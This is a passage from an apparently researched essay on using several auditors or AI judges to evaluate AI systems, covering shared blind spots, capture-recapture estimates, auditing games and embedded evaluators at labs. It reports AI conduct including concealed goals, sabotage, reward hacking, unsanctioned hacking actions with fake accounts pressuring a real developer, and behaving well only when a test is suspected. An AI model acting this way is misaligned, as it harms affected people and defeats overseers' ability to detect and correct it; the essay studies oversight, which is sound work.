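The most direct way to find errors the judges share is to compare their verdicts with something outside the panel, such as a human label, a measurement or the result of running a program. This outside reference is often called an anchor.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) tested this with seven AI judges that read 3,241 solutions to programming problems and decided whether each was correct. The anchor was a program that ran the first fifth of each problem's tests. Replacing a random judge's vote with the program's verdict left the effective number of judges almost unchanged but raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%.

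The whole gain came from the 16% of cases in which the judges had split 4–3, where accuracy rose by 11.2 points. In the other cases at least five of the seven judges agreed, so replacing one vote couldn't change the verdict. Those cases contained 370 of the panel's 569 errors. Accuracy rose to 85.6% if the program's vote always replaced one from the majority side, but following the program alone gave 87.6%.

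As with a reproduced failure, strong outside evidence can be wasted if it counts as just another vote. But the program had an advantage that most audit tests lack. Its tests were part of the full set that defined a correct solution, so it could miss bugs but never reject a correct solution.

Checking everything against outside evidence can be expensive, so a client may want to check only the riskiest agreements. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes this approach with factual claims. When judges accept a type of claim where they tend to miss the same errors, the system sends the claim to be checked against outside evidence.

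The reference labels used as an anchor can be wrong. Suppose every judge is perfect but the labels contain random errors with a variance of 50. Measured against those labels, all the judges appear to make the same errors, with the same variance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that this noise is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole panel.

A second anchor whose errors are independent of the first one's and of the judges' can correct this. The client measures each judge's apparent error on each item against both anchors, multiplies the two results and averages the products. The anchors' own errors cancel out on average, leaving the variance of the judge's real error. The correction worked in simulations, but suitable anchors may be hard to find. When two AI models served as anchors, their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended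 questions. A related method, meant to guarantee a limit on the error of selected answers, gave no useful limit with 80 pairs of answers and would have needed about 100,000.

The two anchors must also not share the judges' mistakes, which could easily happen if the people who wrote the reference answers had help from similar models. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, simulated two anchors, the second of which had errors with a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. A method that trusts the first anchor estimated this correlation correctly when the first anchor's errors were uncorrelated with the shared error. When the first anchor's errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the shared error, the method put the second anchor's correlation at zero and so failed to detect that it shared the judges' mistakes.

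Sunkavalli's method doesn't need a clean anchor, but it assumes that the judges all respond equally to true quality and to a single shared error. It includes a test of this assumption. Six judges from six companies scored 499 maths and science answers, and their scores failed the test. When Sunkavalli applied the method to them anyway, using artificial anchors built with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, it estimated correlations of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The last is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

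A small set of items with reliable answers is probably more useful to a client than these methods. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items. A client who can have experts label that many transcripts could directly measure each AI auditor's error rate and the correlation between auditors' errors, provided the transcripts resemble those the panel will judge.

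That would still measure only how the auditors judge material someone else selected. In all of these experiments, every judge saw the same fixed item and only had to label or score it. Auditors who investigate a system also decide what to test, and each may end up with different evidence, so an effective number measured on fixed items may not apply to them.

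## Experiments with auditors that search for faults

Auditors that search for faults produce a list of findings rather than a label or a score. Even two copies of one model can produce different lists for the same system, because one copy may follow a lead that the other never finds.

A search can also stop too early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on code files containing one to nine security flaws each. In files written in C, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when a file had one, but only 39% when it had nine. Nearly everything it reported was a real flaw, so its errors were mostly omissions.

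Findings are hard to treat as votes because auditors' lists of faults are incomplete. If one auditor reports a fault and another doesn't mention it, the second may have checked that part of the system and disagreed, or may never have looked there. Counting the omission as a vote against the fault treats both cases as disagreement.

### How much two reviewers' findings overlap

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured overlap on 30 documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Claude then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the documents in 900 sessions, under ten set-ups that varied the reviewer and what it knew about the original task.

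Overlap here means the number of findings that two reviews share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

| Pair of reviews | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in the session where it wrote the document | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash twice | 55% |
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 52% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

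Even two reviews by the same model differed a lot, and reviews by different models differed more. Some of the difference between Claude's and Gemini Flash's reviews probably arose because Flash found fewer errors, not because it looked for different ones.

In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, or 57%, while two Claude reviews together found 64, or 43%. But if the two models' searches had been independent, they would have shared about 24 errors (56 × 64 ÷ 150) and found 96 in total. Different models still tend to miss the same errors, as they do when they judge fixed items.

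The mixed pair's advantage may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude on this task. On the 29 documents with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

There are other reasons for caution. Claude's three runs in fresh sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison used the best one. In that run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords because the documents were in Korean. The program could also credit a finding that named the right line but the wrong problem. Song had no raw output for Claude's reviews and treats those records as unverified.

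### A small test with almost no gaps

Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, planted five inconsistencies in a 114-line set of instructions for an imaginary automated system. One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI audited the instructions three times, using the same checklist. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and defect, the model found the defect every time. Grok 4.3 always missed an outdated reference, and Claude Opus 4.8 once missed a mismatch between the field names in two files. Because these were different defects, the four models together found all five.

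Calboreanu takes this as direct evidence against shared blind spots on this test, but it is very weak evidence about other audits. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found all five defects every time, so a panel could not improve on either of them. Five defects are also too few to rule out a large blind spot. If all the models missed the same 45% of defects of this kind, five defects drawn at random would still all be visible about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. These five were not drawn at random either, because they all belonged to categories that an earlier audit had already uncovered.

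That earlier audit is more informative about how searches fail. Copies of Claude examined the 7,152 lines of instructions for a real system in nine rounds, and Calboreanu fixed the defects between rounds. The copies found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects in successive rounds. They found mismatches between files only from the fourth round on, when they began to compare the files' data formats directly. In the first two rounds each copy read one file at a time, and no number of copies working that way could have found a mismatch between two files.

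The counts also show how misleading a quiet round can be. The fourth round found only two defects, and the fifth found eight. (Some of the later ones may have come from the fixes themselves, and the auditors' method was improving throughout.)

### Several investigations of one hidden flaw

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and challenge auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and others ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a goal and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. A client who trusted one team at random would have had a 75% chance of learning the goal, and a client who pooled all four reports would have been certain to learn it. These figures come from one game with four teams, so they are only a rough guide to how good such teams are.

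AI agents can play the same game repeatedly from scratch, whereas people know the answer after the first time. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that investigated the same model using chat, searches of its training data and tools for inspecting its internal activity. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of single investigations. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

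This gain is large, but smaller than independent searches could have produced. If four investigations each have an independent 13% chance of success, at least one succeeds 43% of the time. Anthropic describes the pool as "many agents", so either the investigations tended to fail together or the combining step lost some correct findings. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it may do worse on other models.

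Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of investigations succeeded. The best tool, which makes the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%.

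Overall success rates hide large differences in what each method finds. One set of agents also received reports from Petri, an automated tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another and a judge model scores the results:

| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri reports as well |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
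| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

A client who chose between the two methods by their overall rates would pick chat, and would usually miss the model that gives in to its users.

Repeating a weak method helps less than switching to a better one. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. Auditors discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone, and in 14 of 16 using a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. At those rates, sixteen separate investigations by chat would have a 64% chance of at least one success, while a single investigation with the other tool would have an 88% chance. The rates are rough because each comes from only 16 attempts, but the difference is large.

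However, better tools don't always help. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. With these models, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

Agents that read the Petri reports questioned the model directly only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with the reports spent their questions on Petri's hypotheses. Auditors who see each other's findings at the start may therefore all search the same places. It is probably better for them to search separately first and share their findings afterwards.

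### How an auditor's context changes what it finds

An auditor's starting material can matter even when nobody has told it what the answer is. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test models for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Some auditors received a real codebase as inspiration for their scenarios. Others received transcripts of the target model's behaviour on a related benchmark. Three judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more reward hacking:

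| Auditor | Model under test | No extra material | With a codebase | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Each score is the mean of about 20 audits. The transcripts clearly raised the scores in all four pairs, and the codebase clearly lowered them in the two pairs with Grok as the auditor. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase made no detectable difference, but those scores were already close to the bottom of the scale. Most of the increase from the transcripts appeared even when the auditor saw only a short description of the benchmark. When the researchers described reward hacking to the auditors in different words, the transcripts no longer raised the scores. Neither the transcripts nor the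 codebase had a consistent effect on the scores for two other behaviours, compliance with harmful instructions and giving in to a user's pressure.

Without extra material, the auditors of Grok 4.5 disagreed by about three points. With the codebase they nearly agreed, with scores of 1.3 and 1.6, close to the bottom of the scale. A client who saw only those two scores would probably feel reassured, although auditors with other material had provoked plenty of reward hacking from the same model. The low scores could be accurate, since a model may cheat less in realistic settings. But they measure its behaviour in one kind of scenario, and an average across auditors with different material would measure it over a mixture of scenarios that nobody chose on purpose.

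Auditors who share a list of things to test can be falsely reassured in the same way. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but when the requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of the 375 responses (9.3%) were unsafe. Auditors who used only the English requests would all have missed these failures, however many auditors there were.

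The exact rate is uncertain because the test was small, covered only one older model, and relied on another model's labels, which native speakers didn't check. Gaikwad argues that faster automated searching can't solve the problem, because an auditor that works through a fixed list can't detect what the list leaves out.

### Estimating how many faults nobody found

When several auditors search the same system for faults, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many they missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If few fish in the next catch have marks, the lake probably contains many more unmarked fish.

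Suppose one auditor finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 in common.

1. The second auditor found 10 of the first auditor's 20 faults, or half of them.
2. If the searches are independent and all faults are equally easy to find, the second auditor should also have found about half of all the faults.
3. The second auditor found 15, so the estimated total is 30.
4. Together the auditors found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, which leaves an estimated 5 that nobody found.

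In general, the estimated total is n₁n₂ ÷ m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of faults on both. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small numbers, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 here.

Software engineers have long used the method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to work by Eick and others, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so two auditors' lists are probably too few for a reliable estimate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports that researchers have more recently applied the method to security audits with language models, counting each way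 of examining the system as a separate catch.

The estimate covers only faults that the auditors had some chance of finding, so shared blind spots make it too low. Suppose the system in the example has ten more faults that neither auditor's methods can reveal. The lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 40, and 15 faults remain unfound instead of 5.

Faults that are merely hard to find have a similar effect. Say a system has 20 easy faults, which each auditor finds with probability 90%, and 20 hard ones, which each finds with probability 10%. Each auditor then finds about 20 faults, and about 16.4 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The high overlap makes the search look almost complete:

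| Case | True total | Estimated total | Really unfound | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches, equally easy faults | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| The same lists, with ten faults out of reach | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Half the faults easy, half hard | 40 | 24.4 | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's study | 150 | 102 | 65 | 17 |

The last row applies the formula to the 56 and 64 planted errors that the two models found. Together they missed 65, nearly four times as many as the estimate implies. One likely reason is that both models found some kinds of error much more easily than others. Across the runs, Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors that involved missing context. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original requests in these runs, found 58% and 26%.

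Other mistakes push the estimate up. If five of the faults that only the second auditor reported were false alarms, the true lists would have 20 and 10 entries, with 10 in common. The estimate would fall from 30 faults to 20, all of which the first auditor had already found. Auditors who divide the system between them also overlap little, however thorough they are, so the formula exaggerates how much they missed.

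More elaborate versions can help. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow for differences between faults, between testers or both. But every version relies on an assumption about the faults that no auditor listed, and a client can't test that assumption using the lists. If the findings are verified and the auditors searched the same parts of a system, a client should probably treat the estimate as a minimum.

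Planting known faults gives the client a separate way to estimate how many real faults there are. If a panel finds 57% of the planted faults and 20 real ones, there are perhaps 35 real ones in total. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, and people may struggle to invent kinds of faults they have never thought of.

### Pooling findings and averaging verdicts

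Song's first run can also be used to compare ways of combining two auditors' verdicts. An auditor's verdict on each planted error is 1 if it found the error and 0 otherwise. The correct verdict is always 1, because all 150 errors exist.

| Rule | Planted errors accepted | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an error only if both report it | 23% | 0.77 |
| Random auditor | 40% (expected) | 0.60 |
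| Average of the two | gives 1, ½ or 0 | 0.52 |
| Accept an error if either reports it | 57% | 0.43 |

Averaging the verdicts necessarily beats trusting a random auditor, but it gives only half credit to the 50 errors that one model found and the other missed. Pooling the lists gives those errors full credit. Requiring both auditors to agree is the worst rule here, though it may seem careful.

These figures don't account for false alarms. In an average review by either model, only around 30% of the findings matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had planted. A client who pools the lists therefore has many findings to check. AuditBench has the same problem, since even a successful investigation can contain nine wrong guesses, and the scoring program had the correct answer to compare the guesses with.

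The clearest comparison comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions as controls. Petri then generated about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models, along with average scores for each model and a written summary.

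Both the averages and the summaries singled out only one of the three saboteurs. Samuel Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, then read some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores and identified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The evidence against the other two saboteurs was in the transcripts, and the scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged it. The averages obscured it because all five models, including the harmless ones, often misbehaved in vague and erratic ways. A few damning conversations hardly change an average over thousands. If 20 out of 2,000 score 9 instead of 3, for example, the average rises by only 0.06. One automated auditor ran all these tests, but averaging a panel's verdicts would dilute a rare discovery by one member in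 the same way.

The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so a more careful one might have escaped both methods. The averages would also have exposed all three if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released version of Claude. Averages can work when normal behaviour is steady enough for a small change to stand out.

Petri's written summary also shows a risk of pooling. It was supposed to bring the findings together, but it left out clear examples of sabotage and even explicit statements of intent. In AuditBench, an agent sometimes had the decisive evidence and misread it. Petri's reports described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was its hidden behaviour, but agents took this for a tendency to please the user. A client who wants the benefit of pooling should therefore ask auditors for their most worrying transcripts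 as well as their conclusions, and have someone read the transcripts.

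## Real AI systems examined by several auditors

A client outside an AI company usually can't read the auditors' most worrying transcripts. The developer decides who may examine its unreleased models, what they may see and how much of it they may publish. These terms, which changed a lot in the autumn of 2026, also affect how much evidence the auditors have in common.

### Who examines the same models, and on what terms

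Outside auditors used to see a model mainly when it was nearly finished. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and with independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Those who assessed its o3 model received early versions as well as release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests in separate risk areas, including deception, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems.

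Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists gaps that all tests of a finished model share. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. A further auditor who tests the finished model would not close these gaps.

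In September 2026, after autonomous systems built by OpenAI had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic made a similar promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has begun to receive such access and will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

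Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's tasks include attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

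OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations whose staff will work with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scopes of three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the fourth:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will see |
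|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
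| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What models' internal activity reveals about problems in training | Model internals |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards.) METR has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.

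The assessors' access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't already approved.

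### Divided questions and overlapping evidence

OpenAI's four assessors mostly examine different questions. Apollo might conclude that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, and Transluce might conclude that OpenAI's tests are poor at detecting deception. Both could be right, and an average of their verdicts would not estimate anything. Transluce's finding should instead make a client less confident in any part of Apollo's that depends on those tests.

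The four auditors' evidence overlaps more than their questions do. Apollo and METR will both look at training checkpoints and monitoring records, and Apollo and Transluce will both look at the results of OpenAI's tests. All four, including Goodfire, work on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so their reports will include little about, for example, whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns.

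METR and Accenture are both assigned to cover alignment at Anthropic, so they may eventually each reach a verdict on the same question. The announcements don't describe their scopes in enough detail to be sure.

The same auditor may also examine systems from several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Having the same auditor makes verdicts on different companies easier to compare. But a blind spot in METR's methods would affect its verdicts on every company, and perhaps those of government testers who borrow the methods.

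More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking companies to embed several evaluation organisations. The signatories also want companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff, which a single combined verdict would not show.

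Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators confirm or refute the developer's stated safety claims. This would make their verdicts comparable, because auditors who assess the same written claim answer the same question. But the developer would then choose the questions, so the whole panel could miss a danger that the developer never thought to make a claim about.

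### Two examinations of Claude Mythos 5

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking exercise, in which it was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

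Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were in a test.

This disagreement matters more than the agreement. Suppose a newer model misbehaves in 2% of test runs. If better training explains the low rate, a client might expect roughly 2% in similar real work. If the model behaves better only during tests, the real rate could be closer to the older model's 21%. Two auditors could therefore report the same 2% but expect rates after release that differ tenfold, and averaging their test results would hide this difference.

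The 43 runs also show how easily a small audit can miss a serious problem. If five auditors had each watched one run, and the runs were independent with a failure rate of 9 in 43, there would have been about a 31% chance that none of them saw a failure.

### Two estimates of how much faster Anthropic is working

Anthropic and METR have each published something close to a numerical verdict on the pace of research at Anthropic. The pace matters because AI could speed up AI development so much that safety work falls behind. Anthropic addressed this concern in its August 2026 risk report, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the report's public and private versions. METR followed with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives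 the assessment's main figures.

| | Anthropic, August | METR, November |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much has AI sped up the company's research? | How much faster are its models improving at well-specified tasks than between March 2024 and October 2025? |
| Access | The company's own data and staff | Eleven weeks on site, about 15 interviews, internal data |
| Main method | Internal indicators | Growth in scores on Anthropic's version of a public capability index |
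| Result | "Not yet by a factor of 2" in public, just under 2 in private | About 2, with a benchmark estimate of 1.9 |
| Stated confidence | Private estimate more likely too high than too low, but above 2 is plausible | High uncertainty; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR and Anthropic answered similar but different questions. METR measured the whole acceleration, whatever caused it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the models are improving twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "about 2" could then both be right.

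METR also calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If a client ignored the difference between the questions and averaged this with METR's 1.9, the error identity shows that the average's squared error would be lower than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen figure by (1.97 − 1.9)² ÷ 4, or about 0.001. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers in its analysis. If 1.4 were the true factor, the average's squared error would be 0.286, and the randomly chosen figure's expected squared error would be 0.287.

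The two figures are close partly because both come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. METR's own ranges are more informative: its 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Reporting a result relative to a threshold can also make similar verdicts look different. A reader who learned only that one body said "below 2" and another said "about 2" might think they disagreed, even though the underlying numbers are nearly the same. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of Anthropic's result.

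### The same verdict for different reasons

Anthropic's August report also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

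| | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How high was this risk as of July 15, 2026? | The same |
| Access | Its own models, tests and monitoring | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else |
| Method | An argument built on eight claims | A fairly light review of that argument |
| Result | Low | Low, as a best guess |
| Stated confidence | The evidence could also support "very low" | The report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |

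These two verdicts are on the same question, but the reasons for them differ. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines claims about what the models can do in secret, how likely they are to be misaligned, and how well the company's safeguards would limit the damage. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and it wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

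An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model with enough capability, a dangerous misalignment and a failure of the safeguards. Each probability below assumes that the conditions above it hold:

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable enough | 50% | 2% |
| It is dangerously misaligned | 5% | 50% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 50% |
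| **Overall risk** | **0.5%** | **0.5%** |
| Overall risk from a new model that is certainly capable enough | 1% | 25% |

The average verdict on the current model is 0.5%, and the disagreement term is zero. But for the next model, the reviewer's estimate rises fifty-fold while the developer's only doubles. A client who had asked for the separate probabilities would have expected this divergence.

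Averaging the auditors' estimates for each condition separately gives a different answer even for the current model. The averages are 26%, 27.5% and 35%, which multiply to 2.5%, five times what either auditor reported. A client who gets such a result should find out why the auditors disagree about the conditions before choosing a number.

In METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report, the second body did have its own evidence. Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low, and METR (2026) agreed. But METR found serious flaws in a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, including its small sample, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR accepted it because of its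 own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

By November the two bodies agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but not on whether the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they already had. A table that listed only the risk ratings would show "low" for both and omit this disagreement.

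### When one auditor's evidence comes from the other

An outside review often starts from the developer's own account. For example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with one review by Anthropic colleagues and another by METR. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy of a later report on Opus 4.6, along with other material (METR, 2026).

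In the partial information model, a reviewer who knows only part of what the developer knows can't improve on an honest developer's verdict. The reviewer's value comes from things the model leaves out, such as better reasoning or less reason to be optimistic.

Suppose the true risk is the prior plus two independent pieces of evidence, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer knows both pieces but understates the risk by b points. The reviewer knows one and reports honestly.

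1. The developer's expected squared error is b².
2. The average counts only half of the second piece and has half of the developer's bias, so its expected squared error is 1/4 + b²/4.
3. The average is therefore better than the developer's verdict if b is greater than about 0.58 points.

Averaging in the less informed reviewer helps if the bias is large and does harm if it is small. (If the reviewer's evidence is itself a version of the facts that the developer has slanted, the reviewer inherits some of the bias and the benefit shrinks.)

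### Common errors from tests, redactions and wary models

Auditors can also share a mistake because they use the same test software. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests built by the same partner. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Every auditor who used this set-up and trusted its description would have misread what they saw in the same way.

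Redaction creates a different kind of common gap. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about the pace of research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR said much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and outside experts can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way. The public is then almost in the position of Neyman and Roughgarden's client, who sees only the verdicts.

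OpenAI's assessors face similar limits. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If every report omits the same facts about training or unreleased models, readers can't recover them by reading more reports. Both organisations are allowed to explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could compare them with other evidence that the public never sees.

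A model that recognises tests may be the hardest problem, because it can make separately designed audits fail together. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, five clean reports from five different methods may be worth little more than one. Records of ordinary internal use are probably better evidence, since the model has less reason to suspect an audit. Apollo will check claims at OpenAI, including one that models haven't attempted subversion during such use.

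### Tests by rivals and by governments

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models. This reduces one kind of overlap, because a rival uses tests that the developer didn't design. According to VentureBeat, one reason Anthropic gave for comparing findings was that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful test scenarios.

Rivals also have different incentives, so their biases may partly cancel in an average. This exercise showed no obvious sign of bias against a competitor, as OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. But two leading developers train their models in similar ways and probably worry about similar failures, so a rival's tests are less likely to catch problems that the whole industry overlooks.

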